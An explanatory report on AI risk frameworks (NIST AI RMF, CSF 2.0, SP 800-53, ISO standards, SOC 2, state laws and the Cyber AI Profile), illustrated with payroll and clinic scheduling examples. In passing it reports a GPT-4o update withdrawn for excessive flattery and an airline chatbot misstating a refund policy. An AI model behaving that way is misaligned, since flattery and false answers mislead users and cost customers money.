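# AI risk management frameworks and how they fit into existing security programmes

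## Security programmes, AI risk and the kinds of framework

AI risk management means finding out what harm an AI system could do, deciding how much of that risk to accept, and controlling the rest. Standards bodies, regulators and legislatures have published many documents on how to do it. The best known include the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, and the European Union's AI Act. A bank, hospital or software company that buys or builds AI usually already has a security programme with its own staff, records and audits, so the obvious plan is to extend it. How well that works depends on what the programme contains and which kind of document the organisation is trying to comply with.

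### What a security programme consists of

A security programme protects three properties of information and the systems that hold it: confidentiality (only the right people can read it), integrity (nobody has altered it without permission) and availability (it is there when people need it). Security programmes have much the same parts everywhere, and the easiest way to see them is to follow a single risk, such as the risk that a payroll company's former employees could still log in and copy salary data.

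Under the company's policies, managers report every departure to the IT department the same day. An inventory lists the company's systems and data and the person responsible for each; without it, nobody knows which accounts to close. The risk register records the risk, its owner, its estimated likelihood and impact, and the chosen treatment, which here is to reduce the risk rather than accept it, avoid it or insure against it. Reducing it takes a control, a specific safeguard that someone can test. In this case, a script disables each account within 24 hours of the departure. Monitoring, such as a weekly comparison of active accounts with the staff list, catches cases where the script fails. An auditor then picks 25 people who left last year and asks for each person's ticket and time stamp.

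That last step affects the rest of the programme. A company that closes every account promptly but keeps no record of doing so will do badly in the audit, because the auditor has nothing to test.

A full programme also includes staff training, incident response, contingency planning (how to keep working through an outage) and configuration management (how to approve and record changes to systems). *Information Security Handbook* (Marron, 2026), a draft NIST guide for executives, covers all four. The original handbook dates from 2006. When NIST (2026) announced the draft, it said the new version includes an overview of how the agency's frameworks relate to one another.

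*Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026) describes how technology risk registers also become input to an enterprise risk profile, the overview of main risks that an organisation's leaders work from. NIST already expects AI risks to be included in the same way. Its *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists AI with cybersecurity, privacy and supply chain among the disciplines whose risks an organisation should combine.

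### CSF 2.0, SP 800-53, ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2

Companies rarely invent a programme from scratch. Most build on one or more of four things, two of which come from NIST.

Version 2.0 of the NIST Cybersecurity Framework (CSF 2.0), published in February 2024, lists 106 outcomes that a good programme achieves. NIST groups them under six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Each outcome describes a result and leaves the method open. The one that matters to the payroll company is, roughly, that the organisation defines access permissions in a policy, enforces them and reviews them. To help engineers put the outcomes into practice, NIST supplies "informative references", which link each outcome to passages in other standards. NIST's *Using Informative References for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (2026) announced a short guide to finding and using them. An organisation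 applies the framework by writing a profile. It picks the outcomes that matter to it, records where it stands on each and where it wants to be, and works to close the gap. A profile can also serve a whole industry. NIST is drafting one for semiconductor manufacturing, and after comments on the first draft, NIST (2026) revised the text to make clearer that the profile is voluntary and has no regulatory force.

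NIST Special Publication 800-53 (SP 800-53) is far longer and more specific. It catalogues more than a thousand security and privacy controls and control enhancements in 20 families, such as access control, incident response and supply chain risk management. Many controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. PS-4, for example, requires it to disable departing staff's access within a period it chooses; the payroll company would write "24 hours", and an assessor would hold it to that. Nobody applies the whole catalogue. NIST publishes three baselines, which are selections of controls for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high damage, and users adjust from there. Federal agencies must draw on the catalogue for their own systems, while other organisations use it by choice or because a government contract requires it. NIST keeps revising the catalogue, and in August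 2026 it proposed to bring its guidance on connected devices into line with release 5.2.0 (NIST, 2026).

ISO/IEC 27001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. It is a standard for a management system, which is the set of policies, roles, reviews and records an organisation uses to run its security. Most of its requirements concern management more than technology. Leaders must set objectives, somebody must assess risks by a repeatable method, and the organisation must audit itself and act on the results. An annex to the 2022 edition lists 93 controls. An organisation need not adopt them all, but it must produce a Statement of Applicability that records whether each control applies and why. An outside certification body first reads the documents, then checks what people do in practice. If satisfied, it issues a certificate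 that normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year in between.

A SOC 2 report is an accountant's report on one company's controls, read mainly by that company's customers. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria. Security is always in scope, and the company may add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. The company describes its system and controls, and an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on them. In a type 1 report, the opinion covers the design of the controls on a single date, for example that the account-closing script existed on 30 June and would close the accounts if it ran as described. A type 2 report covers a period, often six or twelve months, and the auditor also tests whether the controls worked throughout. If three of the 25 sampled accounts stayed open for a month, a type 2 report has to disclose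 it. Careful customers ask for type 2 because a type 1 audit doesn't test for such failures.

The payroll company's script counts towards all four. Compliance teams take advantage of this overlap by using crosswalks, tables that match the items of one framework with those of another, so that they can satisfy several auditors with a single piece of evidence. Most attempts to bring AI into a security programme are made in the hope that the same method will work there.

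### Four kinds of document

CSF 2.0, SP 800-53 and ISO/IEC 27001 are three different kinds of document, and a law is a fourth. People who confuse them sometimes claim to be "certified to the NIST framework", which means little because NIST runs no certification for CSF 2.0 or the AI RMF.

| Kind of document | Examples | Who checks | Name of the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | CSF 2.0, AI RMF | The organisation itself, or a consultant it hires | Self-assessment, often in the form of a profile |
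| Control catalogue | SP 800-53 | An assessor, who tests each selected control | Assessment report; for a federal system, an official's authorisation to operate follows |
| Certifiable standard | ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001 | An outside certification body | Certificate |
| Law | EU AI Act | Under the AI Act, the provider or an outside body before sale, and public authorities afterwards | Conformity assessment and declaration of conformity; if things go wrong, an enforcement decision |

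The difference matters most when an organisation falls short. A gap against a voluntary framework has no consequence of its own, and the organisation may decide to accept it. If a control from a catalogue fails, the organisation adds it to a plan for repairs, and the official responsible for a federal system can refuse to let the system run. A serious failure against ISO/IEC 27001 holds up certification until the organisation corrects it. Breaking a law can bring a fine or an order to take the product off the market.

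Some documents fit the table badly. SOC 2 involves an outside examiner, as certification does, but the examiner issues an opinion, which may include reservations, rather than a certificate. Vendors who advertise themselves as "SOC 2 certified" are therefore using the wrong term. Regulators also write guidance for their own inspectors. OCC (2026), from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the US supervisor of national banks, gives examiners a framework for evaluating how banks use AI, so a bank would be unwise to treat it as optional even though it is not a statute.

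A document's legal force can also change while its text stays the same. A customer who writes CSF 2.0 into a contract makes it binding on that supplier. Congress has required federal agencies to follow NIST's security standards, which in turn direct them to SP 800-53. In the EU, the Commission can request a "harmonised standard". Once that standard has been officially cited, a company that follows it gets a "presumption of conformity", which means authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements the standard covers. An ordinary ISO certificate does not create this presumption. An organisation therefore needs to know what kind of document it is reading and who, if anyone, has made it compulsory for that organisation.

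### Where AI strains the programme

In the payroll example, the harm came from a former employee logging in, but AI systems can do harm without an attacker. In 2022 a customer asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, and it answered wrongly that the airline would refund part of the price after the trip. The airline refused the refund, and in 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered it to pay compensation. Nobody had broken in, no data had leaked and the service was running, so every security control around the chatbot could have passed its test at the time. NIST now treats such cases as incidents. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) ("SI" is the US government's new term for AI) summarises a meeting of more than 400 people in May 2026, and it counts harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions as incidents, along with attacks on AI systems.

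The harm can also affect people who have no connection with the security programme. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2023 that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used a facial recognition system that wrongly matched customers with suspected shoplifters, and that staff had followed, searched or publicly accused some of those customers. An ordinary risk register handles this kind of harm poorly. The October draft on technology risk calls for organisations to express risks "in financial, mission, and reputational terms", so that executives can compare them with other demands on the budget. This is useful for budgeting, but it counts the harm to a wrongly accused shopper only when the accusation also harms the company in one of these ways, and most wrongly accused shoppers never sue.

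Security professionals already think about outsiders. NIST's guidance on security risk has long included harm to individuals as a kind of impact, and privacy teams routinely consider it. In the security guidance, though, the harm starts from a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, as when a thief steals records and the people in them suffer. Rite Aid's shoppers, by contrast, were harmed by a system doing its ordinary job badly.

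An AI system's behaviour can also change without any action by the company using it. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. A company whose staff used ChatGPT that week would not have had the change in its own configuration records. Cloud software has always had some of this problem, but a supplier of ordinary software can usually list what is different in a new release. OpenAI's tests before release did not stop this update. A model can also get worse without an update. For example, a fraud detector trained on last year's purchases becomes less accurate when customers start to shop differently.

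The existing programme's inventory, risk register, change approvals and evidence-keeping all carry over, though the organisation has to add AI systems to the inventory and write tests for problems such as wrong answers and unequal error rates. A framework for AI security may not cover every AI risk. For example, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* is a project to write overlays for AI, which are sets of additions and adjustments to the standard controls. By its own description, it focuses on confidentiality, integrity and availability, so an airline could apply every overlay and still have a chatbot that misquotes the refund policy.

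### From "AI" to "SI"

The new term comes from the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September. It directs federal departments and agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the instruction covers official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory material. It is not retroactive, so existing statutes, regulations, contracts and other documents keep their wording until someone amends them.

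"Super Intelligence" in the order covers the same systems as "AI" did before, because the order uses the existing legal definition of AI. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of human-defined objectives, so a tool that ranks job applications counts as "Super Intelligence" in a federal document. Elsewhere the word usually means a hypothetical machine that outperforms people at nearly everything, and a reader who assumes that meaning in a NIST publication will misread it badly. The definition may still change. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey, 2026) reports that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislative language for a federal definition of "super intelligence".

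NIST's publications now use both terms. The overlay project had "AI" in its title until 20 October 2026, when NIST renamed it and noted that it had not changed earlier publications. NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a topic page that was renamed but kept its old date, links to the "AI Risk Management Framework". Version 1.0 of that framework keeps its title, but on 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor called the "SI Risk Management Framework 2.0".

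Other agencies' terminology is also inconsistent. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that extends the change to emails, speeches and job titles but exempts legal language and historical records. In December, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reported both terms on the websites of the State and Energy departments. California's governor, meanwhile, has ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Dickey sees the practical problem for companies as managing two vocabularies that may refer to the same systems in some settings and not in others. Anyone looking for new federal requirements should now at least search for both terms. The abbreviation "SI" can be misleading, because in SP 800-53 it has for years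 been the label of a control family, System and Information Integrity. Control SI-4, for example, covers system monitoring in general and has no special connection with AI.

The AI RMF is easily confused with NIST's older Risk Management Framework, set out in Special Publication 800-37, which many security staff still mean when they say "the RMF". The older framework is a seven-step procedure for federal information systems. The agency prepares, categorises the system by the damage a failure would do, selects controls from SP 800-53, implements them and assesses them. A senior official then decides whether to authorise the system, and the agency monitors it. The AI RMF is voluntary, covers harm to people and society as well as security, and has no control catalogue or authorisation step. A federal agency with an AI system may well use both. A supplier whose customer asks whether it "follows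 the NIST RMF" should find out which one the customer means before answering.

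## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework

The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill, gave NIST two years to develop a voluntary framework for managing AI risks. NIST's *Executive Summary* lists the steps that followed: a formal request for information, three workshops, and public comments on a concept paper and two drafts. More than 240 organisations contributed over 18 months, according to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST released version 1.0 of the AI RMF on 26 January 2023, eight weeks after the release of ChatGPT.

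NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework for organisations of every size and sector and for every kind of AI, so many of its sentences are vague. A sentence about "the AI system" has to fit both a bank's fraud detector and a farmer's crop-spraying drone. The text is easier to follow with one specific system in mind.

An outpatient clinic can buy software that predicts which patients will miss their appointments and books a second patient into the slots of those most likely to be absent. This software can do harm even when nobody attacks it. *Overbooked and Overlooked* (Michele Samorani and colleagues, 2022) studied this kind of scheduling with data from a clinic where Black patients missed more appointments than other patients did. The usual method put Black patients into overbooked slots more often, and they waited about 30% longer.

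### Seven characteristics of trustworthy AI

NIST calls the framework's goal "trustworthy" AI and divides trustworthiness into seven characteristics. AGORA's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) reproduces most of the framework's text, including the definitions.

A system is *valid and reliable* if there is evidence that it does its intended job, and it keeps doing that job under the expected conditions. The clinic's software could predict absences well in the city hospital where its developers trained it but fail in a rural clinic with one bus a day. *Safe* means the system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment, so the clinic should worry about a heart patient stuck in a crowded waiting room.

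Security teams will recognise the *secure and resilient* characteristic. It covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, along with attacks specific to AI, such as data poisoning (planting false examples in the data a model learns from) and model theft. Resilience is the ability to return to normal after something goes wrong, or at least to fail safely.

*Accountable and transparent* means that people can get information about the system and its outputs, and that someone is responsible for the results. NIST distinguishes transparency from both parts of *explainable and interpretable*. Transparency covers what happened, explainability covers how the system reached its output, and interpretability covers why, including what the output means to the person using it. At the clinic, a log would record that the software gave a patient a 70% chance of not coming. An explanation would show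 that two earlier absences and a long journey produced the number. To interpret that number, the receptionist also needs to know that three in ten such patients do turn up.

*Privacy-enhanced* includes protecting personal data, but AI adds the risk that a model will infer facts nobody disclosed. The last characteristic is *fair, with harmful bias managed*. NIST describes three sources of bias: systemic (in institutions and society), computational and statistical (in data and algorithms), and human-cognitive (in how people read the output). None of them requires intent to discriminate. For example, patients without a car may miss more appointments, so a clinic's scheduling software double-books them. They then wait longer, and some leave. If the clinic records those departures as absences, the next version of the model is trained on those records.

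These characteristics can conflict. Techniques that protect privacy can make a model less accurate when data are scarce, which affects decisions about fairness. NIST says that analysis can reveal such a trade-off but cannot resolve it, because the answer depends on the values at stake. The organisation has to make the decision and be able to justify it afterwards.

A security team can take charge of one of the seven characteristics, and a privacy team can take another. The other five need people who know the work the system does, who at the clinic would be doctors, receptionists and whoever handles complaints.

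### The Core and the Playbook

The practical part of the framework is its Core, which has four functions divided into 19 categories and 72 subcategories. Each subcategory describes an outcome, much like those in CSF 2.0.

| Category | Subject | Subcategories |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1 | Policies and processes, from legal duties to retiring old systems | 7 |
| GOVERN 2 | Roles, training and executive responsibility | 3 |
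| GOVERN 3 | Workforce diversity; roles in human oversight | 2 |
| GOVERN 4 | A culture in which teams consider and communicate risk | 3 |
| GOVERN 5 | Feedback from outside the team | 2 |
| GOVERN 6 | Third-party software, data and supply chains | 2 |
| MAP 1 | Context: purpose, users, laws, business value, risk tolerance | 6 |
| MAP 2 | The system's tasks, methods and knowledge limits | 3 |
| MAP 3 | Benefits, costs, scope and human oversight | 5 |
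| MAP 4 | Risks in each component, including bought ones | 2 |
| MAP 5 | Impacts on people, organisations and society | 2 |
| MEASURE 1 | Choice of methods and metrics | 3 |
| MEASURE 2 | Tests of the trustworthy characteristics | 13 |
| MEASURE 3 | Tracking of risks over time | 3 |
| MEASURE 4 | Checks on whether the measurements are any good | 3 |
| MANAGE 1 | Priorities, responses and the decision to proceed | 4 |
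| MANAGE 2 | Sustaining benefits, handling surprises, switching off | 4 |
| MANAGE 3 | Third-party systems and pre-trained models | 2 |
| MANAGE 4 | Monitoring, improvement and communication after launch | 3 |

An organisation may adopt all 72 of the framework's subcategories or choose among them. NIST expects most users to set up Govern first and then go to Map, but it prescribes no order after that. Users should return to earlier functions as a system or its surroundings change.

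The subcategories alone would leave most people unsure what to do, so NIST also publishes the AI RMF Playbook, which gives background, suggested actions and questions to answer in writing for every subcategory. NIST says the Playbook is not a checklist or a set of steps to follow in full, and users can adopt as many or as few suggestions as they like. For anyone preparing for an audit, the questions matter most, because the written answers serve as the evidence.

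### Govern: an inventory entry

Govern applies to the whole organisation, while the other three functions apply mainly to individual systems. Under GOVERN 2.3, for example, executives take responsibility for decisions about AI risk, so these decisions are less likely to be left to the staff who installed the software.

GOVERN 1.6 covers the inventory of AI systems. NIST's Playbook page, *Govern*, suggests naming a person or team to maintain the inventory and deciding which systems belong in it. NIST prefers to include all of them, or at a minimum the high-risk ones. It also suggests deciding what to record about each system: documentation, links to source code, incident response plans, descriptions of the data and contact names. With a good inventory, an organisation can quickly answer questions such as when someone last refreshed a model or how many people its models affect.

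The resulting database entry for the clinic would include the scheduling software, its supplier, the manager responsible for it, the number of patients it affects and the date of its last update. The clinic's security inventory probably lists the scheduling system already, but not the prediction model inside it. Most security programmes should start by adding a few fields to their existing inventory, which takes little work.

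The risk register needs a little more thought. For GOVERN 1.3, which is about matching effort to risk, the Playbook gives the formula security teams already use:

risk ≈ impact × likelihood

An organisation can put the result on a red-amber-green scale or a more elaborate one. The arithmetic is easy to reuse, but the impact score has to include harm to people outside the organisation. If the clinic scores impact only by how a delay affects the clinic, it will rate longer waits for patients without cars as green.

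### Map: the case for using AI at all

In the Map function, an organisation gathers the information it needs to decide whether to build or use an AI system (the "go/no-go" decision). Map's 18 subcategories cover the system's purpose, the people it affects, its expected benefits, its knowledge limits and the risks in its components.

Under MAP 1.1, the organisation writes down the system's intended purpose, setting, users and their expectations, the relevant laws, and the possible good and bad effects on people. NIST's *Map* suggests defining the minimum the system must do to be useful and checking whether a method without AI would give more trustworthy results. It also suggests tracing how a change in the system alters later decisions, and gives the example of how many candidates get a job interview.

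For the clinic, the obvious alternative is to text patients a reminder and let them rebook with one tap. If that halves the absences, the clinic may not need the prediction software. A context document of perhaps three pages records the software's purpose, the people it affects, the alternatives the clinic rejected and why, whether the software supports or replaces the receptionist's judgement, and who is accountable for its decisions.

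Many security programmes have no close equivalent to this document. Security reviewers looking at the same software would classify the patient data, check the supplier and test the login, but they would assume the clinic had good reasons to buy it. Under MAP 1.1, the clinic writes those reasons down so that people can challenge them. The Playbook also suggests that an organisation consider a "no-go" when it finds a system's risks too hard to map, and that it keep vested financial or reputational interests out of the decision. Those interests are difficult to exclude once a company has signed the contract.

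### Measure: limits, results and a list of what nobody measured

Measure is the largest function, with 22 subcategories. Thirteen of them are in MEASURE 2, including separate subcategories for validity, safety, security, privacy, fairness and environmental impact. Under MEASURE 1.3, people who did not build the system take part in regular assessments. Under MEASURE 3.3, users and affected communities can report problems and appeal against outcomes.

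MEASURE 1.1 comes before any testing. According to NIST's *Measure*, the organisation chooses metrics for the risks it found under Map, starting with the most significant, and documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. The Playbook's suggested actions include defining acceptable limits for performance and what to do if the system exceeds them.

The clinic might decide to compare average waits between groups of patients every month and set a limit of five minutes on the difference. It cannot easily measure how many people gave up on the clinic after a three-hour wait, so it adds that to its list of unmeasured risks. It keeps the test plan with its limits, the monthly results and the list as records. The list is especially useful to an auditor because, without it, a missing test could mean either that the clinic found no way to measure the risk or that nobody thought of it.

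Security staff will probably find this function less solid than what they are used to. In the earlier example, an auditor could simply check whether the payroll company disabled an account within 24 hours. The clinic chooses its own metric, groups and limit, so an auditor can confirm that waits stayed within five minutes of each other but not that five minutes was a sensible limit, because the framework contains no numbers to compare it with. NIST is at least working on the method. *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), describes a draft called TEVV-Athlon (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). It is a four-stage procedure for designing evaluations to suit an organisation's own objectives, in place of one-size-fits-all tests.

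### Manage: who may switch it off

Much of the Manage function will be familiar to security teams. Under MANAGE 1.3, an organisation chooses whether to mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept each important risk, as it would in a security risk register. MANAGE 1.4 goes further and calls for the organisation to document the risks that remain for end users and for anyone who later acquires the system.

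MANAGE 2.4 covers switching off an AI system whose performance or results are inconsistent with its intended use. The suggested actions in NIST's *Manage* include reviewing the thresholds that trigger a shutdown, planning a backup, preserving material for forensic and legal review, finding the root cause and setting conditions for bringing the system back. The clinic could write that if the gap in waits exceeds five minutes for two months running, the operations manager turns off double-booking and receptionists schedule by hand. Before any trouble, the clinic would have a record of the threshold, the manager's name and the manual procedure. After a shutdown, it should also have a log of the shutdown, a report on the cause and a signed decision on whether to restart.

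A security programme already has incident and contingency plans with this structure, so the clinic can add a page to them. Security monitoring looks for intrusions and outages, so it would not trigger the incident plan if the scheduling software kept some patients waiting. Somebody has to send the monthly waiting-time figures to the people who run the plan.

A clinic may be able to correct its scheduling software instead of switching it off. When Samorani and colleagues changed the objective to minimise waiting for the group that would wait longest, the racial gap disappeared with little loss of efficiency. A clinic that buys its software can make such a change only if the supplier allows it, which is why GOVERN 6, MAP 4 and MANAGE 3 cover third parties. The Playbook's suggestions for bought systems include testing them without exposing the supplier's proprietary algorithms, giving suppliers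 a way to report known biases, and retiring products whose risks exceed the organisation's tolerance. These terms are reasonable for a new contract, but a small clinic with an old one may be unable to get them.

### What a claim to follow the framework is worth

NIST issues no certificate for the AI RMF and has appointed no official auditors. A consultant can compare a company's practices with the 72 subcategories and write a report, but the report carries only the consultant's own authority. Users may also choose which subcategories to adopt, and there is no required minimum. A company that has only written an AI policy can therefore say it "uses the NIST AI RMF" as truthfully as one that has worked through the whole Core for every system.

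Customers therefore need to ask a supplier making this claim which subcategories it has adopted, for which systems, and whether it can show the records for two or three of those subcategories.

An internal auditor can test the requirements in the organisation's own AI policy like any other control. To test the AI inventory, for instance, the auditor could take ten recent software invoices, find out which products contain AI and check whether the inventory lists them. Companies that need an outside certificate usually use ISO/IEC 42001.

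### Profiles

A profile adapts the Core to a particular setting or technology. An organisation can write its own, as it can with CSF 2.0, and NIST also writes profiles for organisations that share a problem.

The most important profile so far is the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), which NIST released on 26 July 2024, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework*. President Biden had requested it in an executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the profile stayed in place.

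NIST's Generative AI Profile covers twelve risks that generative AI creates or worsens. The content risks are confabulation (confident false statements), dangerous, violent or hateful material, obscene or abusive material, and harm to "information integrity", NIST's term for problems such as disinformation. The misuse and security risks are help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and risks to information security and data privacy. The rest are harmful bias and homogenisation, intellectual property, environmental impacts, people relying on AI too much or in the wrong way, and the difficulty of tracing components from many suppliers.

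The profile suggests just over 200 actions for these risks, each with a code that links it to a subcategory of the Core. For example, MEASURE 2.7 is a single line in the Core about evaluating security and resilience. One of the profile's actions under it is to have testers attack the system, including by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the model will read. An action under MEASURE 2.5, which covers validity, is to check the sources and citations in a system's output before and after launch. Such a check might have helped Air Canada, whose chatbot linked to a page that contradicted its answer.

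A security team could run the prompt injection test with its existing staff, but it would probably need help with most of the other eleven risks.

The next AI RMF profile is at an early stage. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, announce a profile for critical infrastructure, and ANSI's *NIST to Develop Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists energy, water and transportation as example sectors. Infrastructure operators need predictable behaviour more than most users of AI do, because they run industrial control systems, where software moves physical equipment, some of it decades old. The April note therefore stresses "graceful degradation", fail-safe operation and resistance to attack at every stage of a system's life. One example is a plant monitoring system that checks whether changes in its environment have taken it outside the conditions in which engineers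 verified it.

The profile should also help operators tell developers and suppliers what they require. It is still only a plan, and NIST is collecting use cases and complaints about existing guidance. Operators who need guidance today can use the Core and, for security, NIST's Cyber AI Profile, which belongs to CSF 2.0 and not to the AI RMF.

### The revision

NIST always intended to update the framework, but the current revision also responds to the White House AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025. NIST notes that the plan directed it to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

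Some of the passages at risk of removal are easy to find in version 1.0. GOVERN 3 opens with workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility, and MAP 1.2 covers demographic diversity in the teams that establish a system's context. MEASURE 2.12 is less clear-cut because it covers the environmental impact of training models without using the word "climate". Fairness is the hardest case, because testing whether a system makes more mistakes about one group than another is not on the White House's list, but a broad reading of "diversity, equity, and inclusion" could affect it. Employers and lenders would still have to obey discrimination law whatever NIST removed.

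NIST has invited public comment on its draft of 9 December 2026, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0. Version 1.0 remains the finished framework until NIST publishes a final text, and NIST plans to update the Playbook only after the revision. An organisation starting now loses little by using 1.0, since it will need an inventory, test results and a shutdown plan under almost any framework. It would be wise to keep subcategory numbers in a separate column of its records, so that it can update them without changing the evidence if NIST renumbers the Core.

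### State laws that refer to the framework

The AI RMF is voluntary, but at least three states have given it legal weight by passing acts that name it or one of its profiles.

Colorado came first, with an act that the governor signed in May 2024. As signed, it covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make or substantially influence important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. A company using such a system had to run a risk management programme, and the act named the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as standards for judging whether the programme was reasonable. The act also provided an affirmative defence. A company that had broken the act could escape liability by proving both that it had found and fixed the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and that it otherwise complied with the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001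 or an equivalent.

In August 2025 Colorado's legislature postponed the act's start from 1 February to 30 June 2026 without changing its content. Efforts to replace it with a narrower law continued, and the president criticised it by name in a December 2025 order. A company should read the statute now in force before relying on either provision.

Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is much narrower. It requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure, and it names the latest version of the AI RMF as guidance for that policy.

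Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, passed in 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It mainly targets deliberate wrongdoing, such as developing AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to incite people to harm themselves. Like Colorado's act, it gives a defence to those who discover their own violations. One way a company can qualify is to find the violation through an internal review, provided it substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework. The choice of profile is odd, because the act covers every kind of AI, not just generative AI.

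In Colorado and Texas the attorney general enforces the act, and private citizens cannot sue under it. A company raising either defence would need dated records showing what it found, how it found it and what framework it was following at the time. The test results from Measure and the shutdown log from Manage would provide much of that evidence.

As passed, all three acts refer to the latest version of a NIST document, so NIST can change the standard they set for companies without any vote in the state. Because the name has changed, a lawyer could dispute whether the SI RMF 2.0, once final, is the latest version of the "Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework", though a court would probably accept that it is.

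### Gaps in the framework and evidence of its effect

In *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025), Keerthana Madhavan and colleagues tried to measure how much the AI RMF leaves out. They audited it alongside the AI and data protection toolkit of Britain's Information Commissioner's Office and ALTAI, the EU's self-assessment list for trustworthy AI. They identified 136 security concerns across the three documents and calculated four scores, covering severity, exposure to attack, the share of risks left unaddressed and root causes.

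One analysis found that the AI RMF fails to address 69.23% of the risks it identified. The British toolkit left 80% of its high-risk concerns unresolved, and ALTAI had the worst score for exposure to attack, 0.51. The root causes identified were weak implementation guidance in the NIST and British documents and poorly defined processes in ALTAI.

These figures are less exact than they look. Each depends on what the researchers counted as a concern, and a different team reading the same pages could produce a different list. The samples are also small. A result of 69.23% is equivalent to 9 out of 13, or 18 out of 26, so changing the verdict on one or two items would move it by several points. More importantly, the study covers only documents, so it can't show whether companies have closed these gaps in practice, and a company that uses the AI RMF alongside SP 800-53 may have closed many of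 them.

Defenders of the framework reply that NIST never meant it to contain detailed security controls. The passage on secure and resilient AI supports them, since it refers readers to CSF and NIST's older Risk Management Framework. Many organisations that advise NIST want to continue this approach. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises responses to a NIST inquiry about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, and reports that the most common position was to extend existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft, the manufacturer Hitachi, two trade associations and a Georgetown University research centre were among those who wanted profiles and overlays for agents added to the AI RMF, SP 800-53 and CSF 2.0.

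The reply is mostly right, even though companies that sell AI have an obvious interest in avoiding a new set of rules. A general framework should not be faulted for lacking firewall settings. But if the reply is right that profiles and control catalogues have to supply the security, then an organisation that has adopted only the AI RMF has not secured its AI, and the study's complaint about weak implementation guidance stands.

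There is very little evidence on whether the framework reduces harm. Version 1.0 has a section on effectiveness, but it lists benefits that users should expect, such as clearer decisions and better documentation, and leaves the evaluation of results to future work. Nobody seems to have published a study that compares the amount of harm in organisations using the AI RMF with that in similar organisations that do not use it.

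The effect of the AI RMF is hard to measure, partly because there is no certificate for it. Britain has a basic security certificate called Cyber Essentials, and the government reports that organisations with its controls in place make 92% fewer insurance claims. Some of that difference must come from careful organisations being more likely to seek the certificate, but there are at least certificate holders to count. No such list exists for the AI RMF, and "adopting" it can mean anything from writing one policy to implementing all 72 subcategories. The harms are also hard to count, because some, such as a patient waiting an extra half hour, don't lead to an insurance claim.

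## The Cyber AI Profile for the NIST Cybersecurity Framework

The AI RMF leaves most security detail to CSF 2.0, but none of CSF 2.0's 106 outcomes is specific to AI, so a security team has to work out what "an inventory of software" means when some of the software is a language model. NIST is writing the Cyber AI Profile to help with questions like this.

NIST released a preliminary draft of the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, numbered NIST IR 8596, on 16 December 2025 (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025). The draft goes through the CSF's 106 outcomes one by one and notes what AI changes about each. It adds no new outcomes and is written for readers who already have a security programme. An organisation that keeps its CSF profile in a spreadsheet can therefore use the draft by adding a few columns.

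### Focus areas and priorities

NIST sorts its notes, which it calls "considerations", into three focus areas. *Secure* covers protecting an organisation's own AI systems, including their training data and suppliers. *Defend* covers using AI in the security team's work, and *Thwart* covers withstanding attackers who use AI.

A car insurer that sets premiums with a machine-learning model would protect the model from theft and tampering under Secure. Under Defend, it might buy an AI tool that sorts security alerts, and would have to make sure attackers couldn't mislead it. Under Thwart, it would train finance staff to expect phone calls that use a convincing AI copy of the chief executive's voice. That training is worthwhile even in a company that uses no AI. When NIST announced the draft, Barbara Cuthill, one of its authors, said that every organisation would ultimately have to deal with all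 three areas.

Each outcome has a separate priority rating for each focus area, which makes 318 ratings. A 1 means high priority, and the organisation should typically act on the outcome immediately, as far as its resources allow. Outcomes rated 2 (moderate) come next. A 3 ("foundational") means the outcome is generally important but may be less urgent, which NIST insists is not the same as low priority. Megas and colleagues call the rating "a subjective exercise" and expect organisations to adjust the results to their own circumstances.

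The Govern and Identify functions contain 52 of the 106 outcomes. Under Secure, 12 of these are rated 1, 17 are rated 2 and 23 are rated 3.

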